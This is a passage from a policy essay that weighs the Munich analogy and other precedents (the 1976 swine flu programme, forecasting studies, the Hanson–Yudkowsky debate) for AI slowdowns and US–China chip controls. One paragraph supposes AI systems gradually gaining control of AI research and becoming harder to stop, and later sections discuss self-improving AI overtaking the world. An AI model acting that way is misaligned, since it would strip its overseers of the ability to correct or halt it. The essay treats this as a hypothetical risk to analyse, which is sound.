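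Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* defends the older policy on renting as a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese customers away from Chinese chipmakers and gave the United States a chance to see what those customers were doing. The column also cites a Reuters report that tighter controls had slowed Chinese progress within weeks, though a few weeks is very little time to judge this.

### Whom would a slowdown appease?

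None of the remarks about AI quoted above mentions Munich or appeasement. People looking for a historical precedent for the danger often chose a different one. In 2008 the historian Timothy Garton Ash and other writers asked whether Russia's war with Georgia was "a new Munich", but his precedent for AI is the atomic bomb. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) fears that even a disaster on that scale would not bring governments together. James, in *人工智能大赌局* ("The great AI gamble"), compares both governments' bet on AI to the defence of Stalinism, which excused immense suffering for the sake of rapid modernisation.

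In *No This Is Not Yalta Mark II Nor Appeasement Mark II*, O'Brien objects to commentators who applied the word "appeasement" to Trump's policy towards Vladimir Putin.

Munich has come up before in a dispute over limiting a technology. In 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for sanctions relief, and Senator Ted Cruz called the deal "the worst betrayal since Munich", according to The New Republic. But the deal limited only Iran's programme, and the concession to Iran was sanctions relief, whereas a joint slowdown of AI would limit both sides.

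A minister who called the slowdown another Munich would first have to decide who corresponds to Hitler. The obvious candidate is China, whose government adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Anthropic argues that democracies should build the most capable systems first, because the countries that do so will shape the rules for using them. These are reasons to care who leads, but they do not show that China would respond to a concession by demanding more.

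*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for stressing hostility towards China and ignoring the "security dilemma", the mutual fear behind the spiral model. The Global Times's reaction fits that model fairly well, since the newspaper treated a plan that Trump thought too soft as a new way to contain China. But a government with aggressive aims would also have reason to complain about containment, so the complaint does not show which model applies.

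A government might instead be appeasing an AI company. Sacks said it would "look like blackmail" if Amodei and Altman demanded their preferred regulations in exchange for slowing down, and he accused them of wanting to form a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

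Refusing to regulate can also be a concession to companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how tech companies have used the threat of China to argue against rules. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition in America would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In this version of the analogy, the companies have repeatedly asked for more freedom, and a government would stop appeasing them by passing a law.

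The third candidate is an AI system. The concession would be control over AI research, which people hand over a little at a time because the systems do the work quickly. Even if a system did not see this as weakness, each transfer could make it more capable and harder to stop, much as gaining the Czech border forts made Germany's next move easier. Nobody has shown that today's systems have lasting aims of their own, so this comparison describes a risk rather than an existing adversary.

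"No appeasement" supports Trump's policy of refusing to slow down if China is the aggressor, but it supports Amodei's policy if the danger comes from the AI itself.

### What could a government take back?

Czechoslovakia got its border forts back only after a world war, so one test of an AI policy is how easily a government could reverse its concessions.

| Concession | Who gains | Could the government take it back? |
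|---|---|---|
| Czech border forts, 1938 | Germany | Only by war |
| Chips sold to Chinese companies | China | No, though it could stop selling more |
| Chips rented to Chinese companies | China | Yes, but not the models already trained on them |
| A slowdown by one American company | Its American rivals first, then perhaps China | It could speed up again, but not recover the lost time |
| A mutual, verified slowdown | Neither side, if both comply | Yes, both could speed up again |
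| Control over AI research given to AI systems | Possibly the systems | Perhaps not |

Selling chips is the closest match to Munich, because the buyer gets a lasting advantage that the seller cannot recover if the buyer's promises turn out to be false. The match is inexact because chips go out of date within a few years and the seller can make better ones, whereas Czechoslovakia could not replace the mountains it lost. Beijing's decision to pause the orders is also hard to fit into the Munich lesson, in which the aggressor takes what it is offered and asks for more. China did, however, want the United States to loosen the controls in general, and it had separately asked for access to a fast kind of memory that its AI companies lacked.

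Before President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, Washington wanted China's help against cyberattacks that use AI and wanted AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. If the United States had traded chips for such promises, it would have done as Chamberlain did and given up something it could not easily take back in return for an assurance about future conduct. Tech Trenches called concessions on chips unlikely at that meeting.

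A mutual slowdown differs from appeasement because each side gives up the same thing at the same time. If inspectors found that China was cheating, American companies could go back to full speed, though they would have lost some ground, depending on how quickly the inspectors noticed. Countries that back down seem to face more challenges later, but a country that accepts a limit only because its rival accepts the same one has not obviously backed down.

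A slowdown by one company is riskier for that company than for the country. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Anthropic's six-week delay probably helped Google more than it helped China.

Munich does offer a useful question about buying time: who gains more from the delay? Amodei objected to the 2023 pause on similar grounds, asking what anyone would have done with the extra time. His answer now includes research into how models work inside and longer testing before release. A government could require companies to show what they had learned from this work, and end the slowdown if they had learned little.

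### A prize that may harm its winner

The Sudetenland was valuable to whoever held it, and when Germany took it in 1938, its border forts could not act on their own against the German army. Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on roughly that kind of danger, because a country could win the race to build a powerful AI system and then lose control of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose two states must each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead, so each scores 0. Racing may also cause a disaster in which each state loses a further 100. The probability of disaster is p if one state races and q if both do.

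If the rival holds back, a state can expect:

- 10 − 100p from racing
- 0 from holding back

If the rival races, it can expect:

- −100q from racing
- −10 − 100p from holding back

The table applies these sums to three levels of danger.

| p and q | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.12 | Race: 10 − 5 = 5. Hold back: 0 | Race: −12. Hold back: −10 − 5 = −15 | Race, whatever the rival does |
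| 0.15 and 0.20 | Race: 10 − 15 = −5. Hold back: 0 | Race: −20. Hold back: −10 − 15 = −25 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.15 and 0.30 | Race: 10 − 15 = −5. Hold back: 0 | Race: −30. Hold back: −10 − 15 = −25 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At the lowest level of danger, the two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both race and expect to lose 12, although each would score 0 if both held back. At the middle level they are in a Stag Hunt, which Kluth suggests as a better game for the United States and China to play. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one goes after a rabbit, the other gets nothing. Each state does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it doesn't. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.20, they would be playing Chicken, and each would do best by doing the opposite of its rival.

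In every row of the table, the rival wants the same prize and does the same harm by winning it. Only the danger of the technology changes, and this is enough to change the advice from always racing to always holding back. A government can't learn anything about p or q from Munich.

The Munich analogy could change the other numbers. If the rival were another Hitler, the loss from falling behind might be 40 instead of 10. At the highest level of danger, a state that held back while such a rival raced would then expect −40 − 15 = −55, which is worse than the −30 from racing, so it should race if the rival does. But if the rival holds back, racing still gives −5 and holding back still gives 0, so even a more frightening rival is no reason to refuse a limit that it is actually keeping.

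Trump could reply that the prize is larger too. If winning alone were worth 40, racing against a rival that held back would give 40 − 15 = 25, and racing would again be the best choice in every row. "Whoever wins AI wins" makes sense as a claim that the prize is enormous compared with the danger. To defend that claim, he would need an estimate of the danger, and a disaster that killed everyone would be a loss of far more than 100 on this scale.

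### If the rival doubts the danger or cheats

A hawk can accept all these calculations and still oppose a slowdown, because the rival will act on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose the middle row is correct but the rival believes the first. The rival will race whatever the other state does, and the other state's best reply is to race as well, for a payoff of −20 instead of −25. Convincing one government of the danger would then achieve nothing unless someone also convinced the other.

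It is not obvious which government doubts the need to slow AI. Trump has publicly dismissed the danger, so Chinese officials have good reason to think that the United States will race. Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control. Garton Ash suspects that Xi would prefer control by the Chinese Communist Party, and the Hindustan Times column finds little evidence so far that China wants to manage AI jointly.

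Cheating is a problem even when both sides believe in the danger. Let c be the chance that a rival promises to hold back but races in secret. In the middle row, a state that keeps its own promise can expect −25c. If it races, it can expect

−5 × (1 − c) − 20c = −5 − 15c.

Holding back is better as long as c is below 0.5. For this agreement to be worthwhile, inspectors would have to make cheating less likely than not, but they would not have to catch every violation. In the first row, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspection, because each state would rather race even if it were certain that the other was holding back.

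The 0.5 threshold comes from invented numbers, but it shows what the hawk and the supporter of a slowdown need to argue about. Amodei's evaluators could check American companies, but an evaluator inside Anthropic cannot tell Washington what a company in Beijing is doing. An agreement with China would need its own inspectors, and Amodei accepts that compliance would be hard to verify.

Chip controls could make a slowdown safer but harder to negotiate. If China cheated, it could not get as far with fewer chips before inspectors noticed, and a longer American lead would leave more room for a mistake. But the controls also give China a reason to believe that the slowdown is meant to keep it behind. Unlike Chamberlain, who conceded before he knew whether Hitler would keep his word, the United States could offer to relax the controls in stages after inspectors had confirmed that both countries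 were complying.

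## Methods for testing a precedent, and how well they work

Relaxing chip controls in stages would test China's promises, but governments seldom test a precedent so carefully before acting on it. Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who taught officials at Harvard, described how to do this in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Researchers have since measured how well similar methods predict strikes and takeovers, but a technology without precedent is a harder case for them.

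### Neustadt and May's procedure

Officials first list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. For each precedent that has come to mind, they then list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. They also trace the history of the issue itself, because a dispute that looks like 1938 may have started for different reasons.

Next they test each presumption. Each person gives odds that it is true, and people whose odds differ have to explain why. Finally the group asks what new fact would change its decision. In the imaginary cabinet, the minister who said "This is Munich" would have to list the rival's further aims as "presumed" and then say what the rival could do to prove the presumption wrong.

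Neustadt and May named the last question after Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington. He asked it at a meeting about influenza in March 1976, and nobody answered.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus. Scientists linked it to the pandemic of 1918 and thought pigs had carried it since then. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts the American death toll in 1918 at about 546,000 and says young, healthy people died in the greatest numbers.

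On 10 March a committee of experts advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, that a new pandemic was possible. Three days later the agency's director, David Sencer, recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March. If the committee had used Neustadt and May's procedure, its list might have looked like this:

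| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The virus had infected more than 200 recruits and passed from person to person | Whether it would spread beyond the base | A relative of the 1918 virus might be as deadly |
| Most cases were mild, and at most two recruits had died | How severe a wider outbreak would be | One dose would protect everyone, including children |
| People under 50 had no antibodies to it | How often the vaccine would cause rare side effects | Manufacturers would not need special legal protection |
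| Searches near the base had found no other cases | How fast states could vaccinate people after a second outbreak | The public would want the vaccine |

The lack of antibodies was a structural similarity to 1918 because it could let the virus spread. But nothing at Fort Dix suggested that the virus was as deadly, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, recalls one expert who doubted that a pandemic was coming. This expert said that influenza epidemics begin like a cloudburst, for instance in a cluster of schoolchildren. Krause, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases at the time, supported mass vaccination.

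The much milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were also available as precedents. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) say that the CDC stressed those two and deliberately played down 1918. They say an official in the health department then raised 1918 in a memo to the White House. Sencer lost his job over the programme and had reason to defend his advice, but other evidence also suggests that the warnings became more severe as they moved up through the government. In mid-March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans.

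Some of the alarm came from a supposed pattern. The influenza researcher Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that February that pandemics came every 11 years. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics were 11 years apart, but the gap before that was 39 years.

Several of the programme's presumptions turned out to be wrong. Trials showed that one dose did not work for children, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Vaccination began only on 1 October. Doctors then noticed that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote "The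 killer never came" in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, had requested.

### What an answer to Alexander would have changed

Alexander worried about side effects that nobody knew of yet. *Reflections*, the last chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's study, summarizes his question as what evidence, on which matters, would make the committee change course, and what it would do instead.

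Answering him would have shown that the plan combined two decisions with different deadlines. The government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject people with it. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have set a trigger for injections that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

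Ford attached no such condition in March. Through the spring and summer, health officials watched the Southern Hemisphere, where it was winter, and found no epidemic. This was a reason to reconsider, but Ford's advisers could still tell him that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. Because he had set no condition in advance, the absence of an epidemic did not change his mind.

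The advisers had made this worse by refusing to give odds. Sencer and the assistant health secretary, Theodore Cooper, were proud of not putting a number on the danger, because they considered doing so unscientific. But "possible" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and those might justify different programmes.

Neustadt and Fineberg don't claim that better questions would have stopped the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme. Officials remembered the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and would presumably have responded in some way. Neustadt and May's procedure would more likely have changed the scope and timing of the response. This judgment relies on hindsight, as does most of the case for the procedure, which they developed by studying decisions whose outcomes they already knew.

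### Was vaccination a reasonable precaution?

Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme for the CDC, argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate.

A rough calculation supports them on the value of having a vaccine. Suppose there was only a 1% chance of a pandemic, and that it would have been a tenth as deadly as the one in 1918. The expected toll was then

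0.01 × 54,600 = 546 deaths.

A programme that prevented a quarter of those deaths would have saved about 136 people on average. At one case in 100,000, vaccinating 45 million people would have caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, from which most patients recover.

But this compares vaccination only with doing nothing, as the committee did. The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones later explained the committee's reasoning with a four-cell table, in which avoidable harm to health occurred only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. The table below adds the option missing from his.

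| | If a pandemic came | If none came |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate before any second outbreak | The most protection | Wasted money and some side effects |
| Make the vaccine and wait for a second outbreak | Less protection, because some people would get it too late | Wasted money but no side effects |
| Do nothing | The most deaths | No cost |

The argument for vaccinating early therefore depends on how much protection people would have lost by waiting. Sencer feared that influenza would spread faster than anyone could organise a campaign. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and finished vaccination within two months if swine flu had returned. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate vaccinating the whole country would have taken almost a year. A visible epidemic would have brought far more people to the clinics, but two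 months still looks optimistic.

Krause cites a later estimate that each infected person at Fort Dix passed the virus to an average of 1.1 or 1.2 others, which suggests that it would not have caused a major epidemic. Nobody had that estimate in 1976, and an average above 1 still allows an outbreak to grow. Krause also says he was criticized a few years later for responding too slowly to AIDS. A rule of always acting early, or always waiting, would have failed in one of the two cases.

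Making the vaccine was a reasonable precaution. Vaccinating people before a second outbreak was defensible but much less clearly right. The easiest mistake to avoid was committing to both in March without setting a date or event for reconsidering the decision.

### Testing structured analogies on real conflicts

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes officials who relied on a single analogy. They approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, based on a comparison with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

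Green and Armstrong tested whether a stricter procedure would make analogies more useful for prediction. They wrote short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. Experts recruited by email forecast the outcomes in one of two ways.

Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others described as many similar cases as they could, listed the similarities and differences, and rated each case from 0 to 10 for similarity. They then chose the possible outcome closest to what had happened in each case. The researchers used the outcome chosen for the highest-rated case as the forecast, whatever the expert expected.

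| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, from experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| The same, where the expert also had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The last figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007) reported the same main results when they published the study.

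Unaided expertise improved accuracy very little. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which undergraduates forecast 29% of conflicts of this kind correctly. Experts with five or more years in conflict management gained slightly less from structured analogies than those with less experience. Having several cases in mind and having lived through one of them helped more than years in the field.

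In 22 cases, the experts predicted an outcome that their own analogies did not support, and they were right 25% of the time. The researchers' rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right 45% of the time, so part of the benefit came from having a rule make the final prediction instead of the expert. The choice of rule also mattered. Four other rules, which used all the analogies instead of only the closest one, got about 40% right.

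Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the results varied widely among them. With analogies, accuracy rose from 50% to 92% on the dam dispute but fell from 73% to 57% on the nurses' pay claim. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They treated 44 forecasts as unaided judgment, although they came from people who had tried and failed to think of analogies. Counting those forecasts with the analogy group instead would lower its accuracy to roughly 42%, still better than 32%.

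In 2015, Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues reported a smaller benefit from structured analogies, which improved forecasts of special events by about 8% over unaided judgment. They found larger gains when experts worked in groups, whereas collaboration had made no difference in Green and Armstrong's study.

The evidence therefore modestly supports using several precedents, rating them before predicting, and sticking to a rule chosen in advance. But strikes and takeovers are common, and the method works only if somebody can think of a similar case. It was also designed to predict what people will decide, not what a new machine can do.

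### Simulated firms in unfamiliar markets

Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2005), in *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*, studied how people use analogy in settings that are new to them. Such analogies have both succeeded and failed in business. The founder of Toys 'R' Us modelled his toy shops on supermarkets, and the founder of the office supplier Staples then copied Toys 'R' Us. Enron, which had apparently succeeded in trading gas and electricity, expected trade in internet capacity to work the same way, but the venture was a disaster.

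Gavetti and colleagues built a computer model of firms entering an unfamiliar industry. In the main version, it works like this:

1. A firm makes nine yes-or-no choices in three groups of three, so it has 2⁹ = 512 possible strategies. The majority within each group sets a broad policy, such as selling cheaply in large volumes.
2. The computer gives every strategy a level of performance. The payoff from each choice can depend on the firm's other choices and on the industry.
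3. Four visible features describe an industry, for example whether its customers have similar tastes. Three of them affect the payoffs, and the fourth is irrelevant. With two possibilities for each feature, there are 16 industries: the new one and 15 that the firm may know.
4. A firm using analogy has an opinion about which features matter. It finds the known industry that best matches the new one on those features and copies the broad policies that worked best there.
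5. The firm then changes one detailed choice at a time and keeps the changes that improve its performance. A firm without an analogy does the same from a random starting point.

The researchers repeated this for 1,000 sets of industries. Firms that paid attention to the three relevant features did best. Knowing about more industries kept improving the results, but knowing each industry in more depth soon stopped helping. Neither helped much when a firm paid attention to the wrong features. In the model, as in Hesse's conditions for a good analogy, success depends on knowing which similarities affect the outcome.

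A firm that looked only at the irrelevant feature still beat one with no analogy, because the industry it copied sometimes matched the new one on other features by luck. But the comparison was uneven, so it doesn't show that any precedent is better than none. The researchers had made the firm without an analogy keep the broad policies it drew at random. When they let that firm change those policies, it typically did better than a firm that kept a poor analogy.

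Holding on to a good analogy did no harm, because a firm that started in the right place had no reason to leave. A real firm can't be sure whether its analogy is good, so the safest lesson is to use a precedent as a starting point and be ready to abandon it.

Analogy helped most when the broad policies depended strongly on one another but the details within each policy did not. Suppose a shop can succeed with low prices and huge volume, or with high prices and expert service, but not with a mixture. If it changes one thing at a time, it may never get from one successful combination to the other, whereas a precedent gives it a whole combination to copy. A new system of regulation could have the same problem, since inspections, licences and penalties may work only together.

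Farjoun (2008), in *Strategy making, novelty and analogical reasoning*, replied that analogy "is not necessarily superior" in such settings if the alternatives are described differently. The model's main alternative to analogy was blind trial and error, but people can also work through an option in their heads or combine several methods. In their reply, Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2008) summarised this part of his criticism as saying that they had overstated the role of analogy by leaving out other ways of thinking.

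The model's assumptions limit how much it can show about a technology without precedent. The computer generates industries so that those with similar relevant features have similar payoffs, but nobody knows whether that holds for a new technology. The simulated firm can also see whether a small change will raise its payoff before making it, and no mistake ever puts the firm out of business.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on reasoning without a reference class

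Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this could happen within weeks or even hours, while Hanson thought it very unlikely.

Hanson reasoned from his reference class of past speed-ups in growth. If AI or something similar sped up growth as much as farming and industry had, the world economy might double about every month instead of every fifteen years. He still expected many people and firms to share in the next speed-up, because earlier gains had spread from one group to others through trade and copying.

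Yudkowsky objected that these events shared a surface similarity, a sudden rise in growth, but not a deep cause. The human brain had stayed much the same from the first farms to the first computers, so economic history showed what one kind of brain could do with better tools. An AI that redesigned itself would change the thing that did the inventing, and he saw no reason for old growth rates to hold after that.

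The post *The Weak Inside View* accepts reference classes for familiar problems but not for something truly new. For new problems, it argues that people should work out what causes what, and draw only loose conclusions, and only where the support mostly favors one side.

Hanson rejected the claim that he was arguing from analogies and Yudkowsky from causes. He replied that every argument keeps some details and leaves out others, so the question is which simplifications to trust. He preferred those that had already proved useful in many cases, such as those from the economics of growth and innovation. Yudkowsky's account of self-improving AI had not yet explained anything people could check.

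This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky, but Hanson also had little history to draw on. He relied on about four speed-ups, fewer than the sixteen night raids from which the Air Staff predicted the bombing of London.

In the case of Yudkowsky and Hanson, reasoning from causes has no clearly better record than reasoning from precedent. In 2008 Yudkowsky scorned people who expected neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, to become intelligent because they resembled the brain. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. He could fairly say that the resemblance was still a bad reason, and that the networks succeeded because of how engineers trained them and how much computing power they used, but he had not foreseen that either. Hanson did no better on one important point, since he expected computer copies of human brains to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI. Several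 AI companies have so far stayed fairly close to one another, as he predicted, but this does not settle what would happen if AI took over most AI research.

There is also broader evidence against trusting a causal theory just because it sounds deep. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of political forecasts and found that experts who relied on one big idea predicted worse than those who drew on many. The swine flu decision also rested partly on the causal argument that the virus could spread because people under 50 had no antibodies. Neustadt and Fineberg list "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meagre evidence" among the main features of that decision.

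Other causal arguments have done well. Molina and Rowland predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had seen it, and Oppenheimer and his colleagues were largely right in 1946 about the physics of uranium. In these cases, scientists could test the separate steps in a laboratory, though not the whole prediction. So far, few steps in Yudkowsky's argument can be tested this way. His later near-certainty of human extinction also seems to go beyond what his own rule for new problems allows, unless he thinks the support is extremely lopsided.

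### Models, experiments and decisions in stages

A government with no good precedent can still learn in other ways, but all of them work less well when the mistake they are meant to prevent would leave no chance to try again.

It can calculate the danger from a causal model, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did when they asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the model may be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, showed how much this can matter when the calculated risk is tiny. The true risk is

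(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error. If the risk of disaster given such an error is one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. For an ordinary danger this hardly matters, because people will discover the error through experience. When the danger is human extinction, the only safeguard is to have other people check the calculation by different methods beforehand.

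Experiments can correct a model, but small ones miss rare harms. The swine flu trials showed that children needed a second dose, but they were unlikely to reveal a one-in-100,000 risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. In a trial of 10,000 people, the chance of seeing even one extra case would be about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 people. Sencer and Millar also concluded that some side effects appear only after very large numbers of people have received a drug.

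For a technology that might be catastrophic, even a huge trial may not help because, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out, developers can safely test only the weaker versions. Developers can increase power gradually to narrow the gap between what they have tested and the system they are worried about, but they can't close it without running that system.

People can also rehearse a decision. In related experiments by Green, people who acted out the roles of the parties to a conflict predicted 62% of the decisions correctly, compared with about 45% for structured analogies. Neustadt and Fineberg quote a health official who thought all the swine flu programme had needed was a day around a table imagining everything that could go wrong. Farjoun also argues for mental experiments and for combining methods. Rehearsals should be most useful for predicting how governments or companies would react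 to a new technology, because those are familiar kinds of actor. People are much less qualified to play an AI system that may not think as they do.

Staged decisions require less foresight. A government takes a step it can reverse, decides in advance what evidence would justify the next one, and stops if that evidence doesn't appear. Making the swine flu vaccine but keeping it in storage would have been a staged decision. Governments took this approach with the ozone treaty, which they tightened as they learned more.

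This works only if

time to notice the warning + time to respond < time until the harm is irreversible.

In 1976 officials could have noticed a second swine flu outbreak within weeks, so the dispute was mainly about how long vaccination would take. With ozone depletion, they had decades both to detect the damage and to respond. If a danger developed before officials could meet, or without warning, waiting for a trigger would amount to having no plan. A trigger also works only if someone is willing to act on it. Sencer and Millar think that making the swine flu programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop.

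Governments can deal with part of this problem by changing what the trigger does. People usually carry on until they see evidence of harm, but if the harm would be irreversible, they can agree not to take the next step until they have evidence that it is safe. In 1976 this would have meant keeping the vaccine in storage, at the risk of vaccinating people too late if the virus had spread. For a powerful new technology, it would mean giving up or delaying benefits while researchers looked for evidence they might never find. A rival that thought the danger was small might also not wait.
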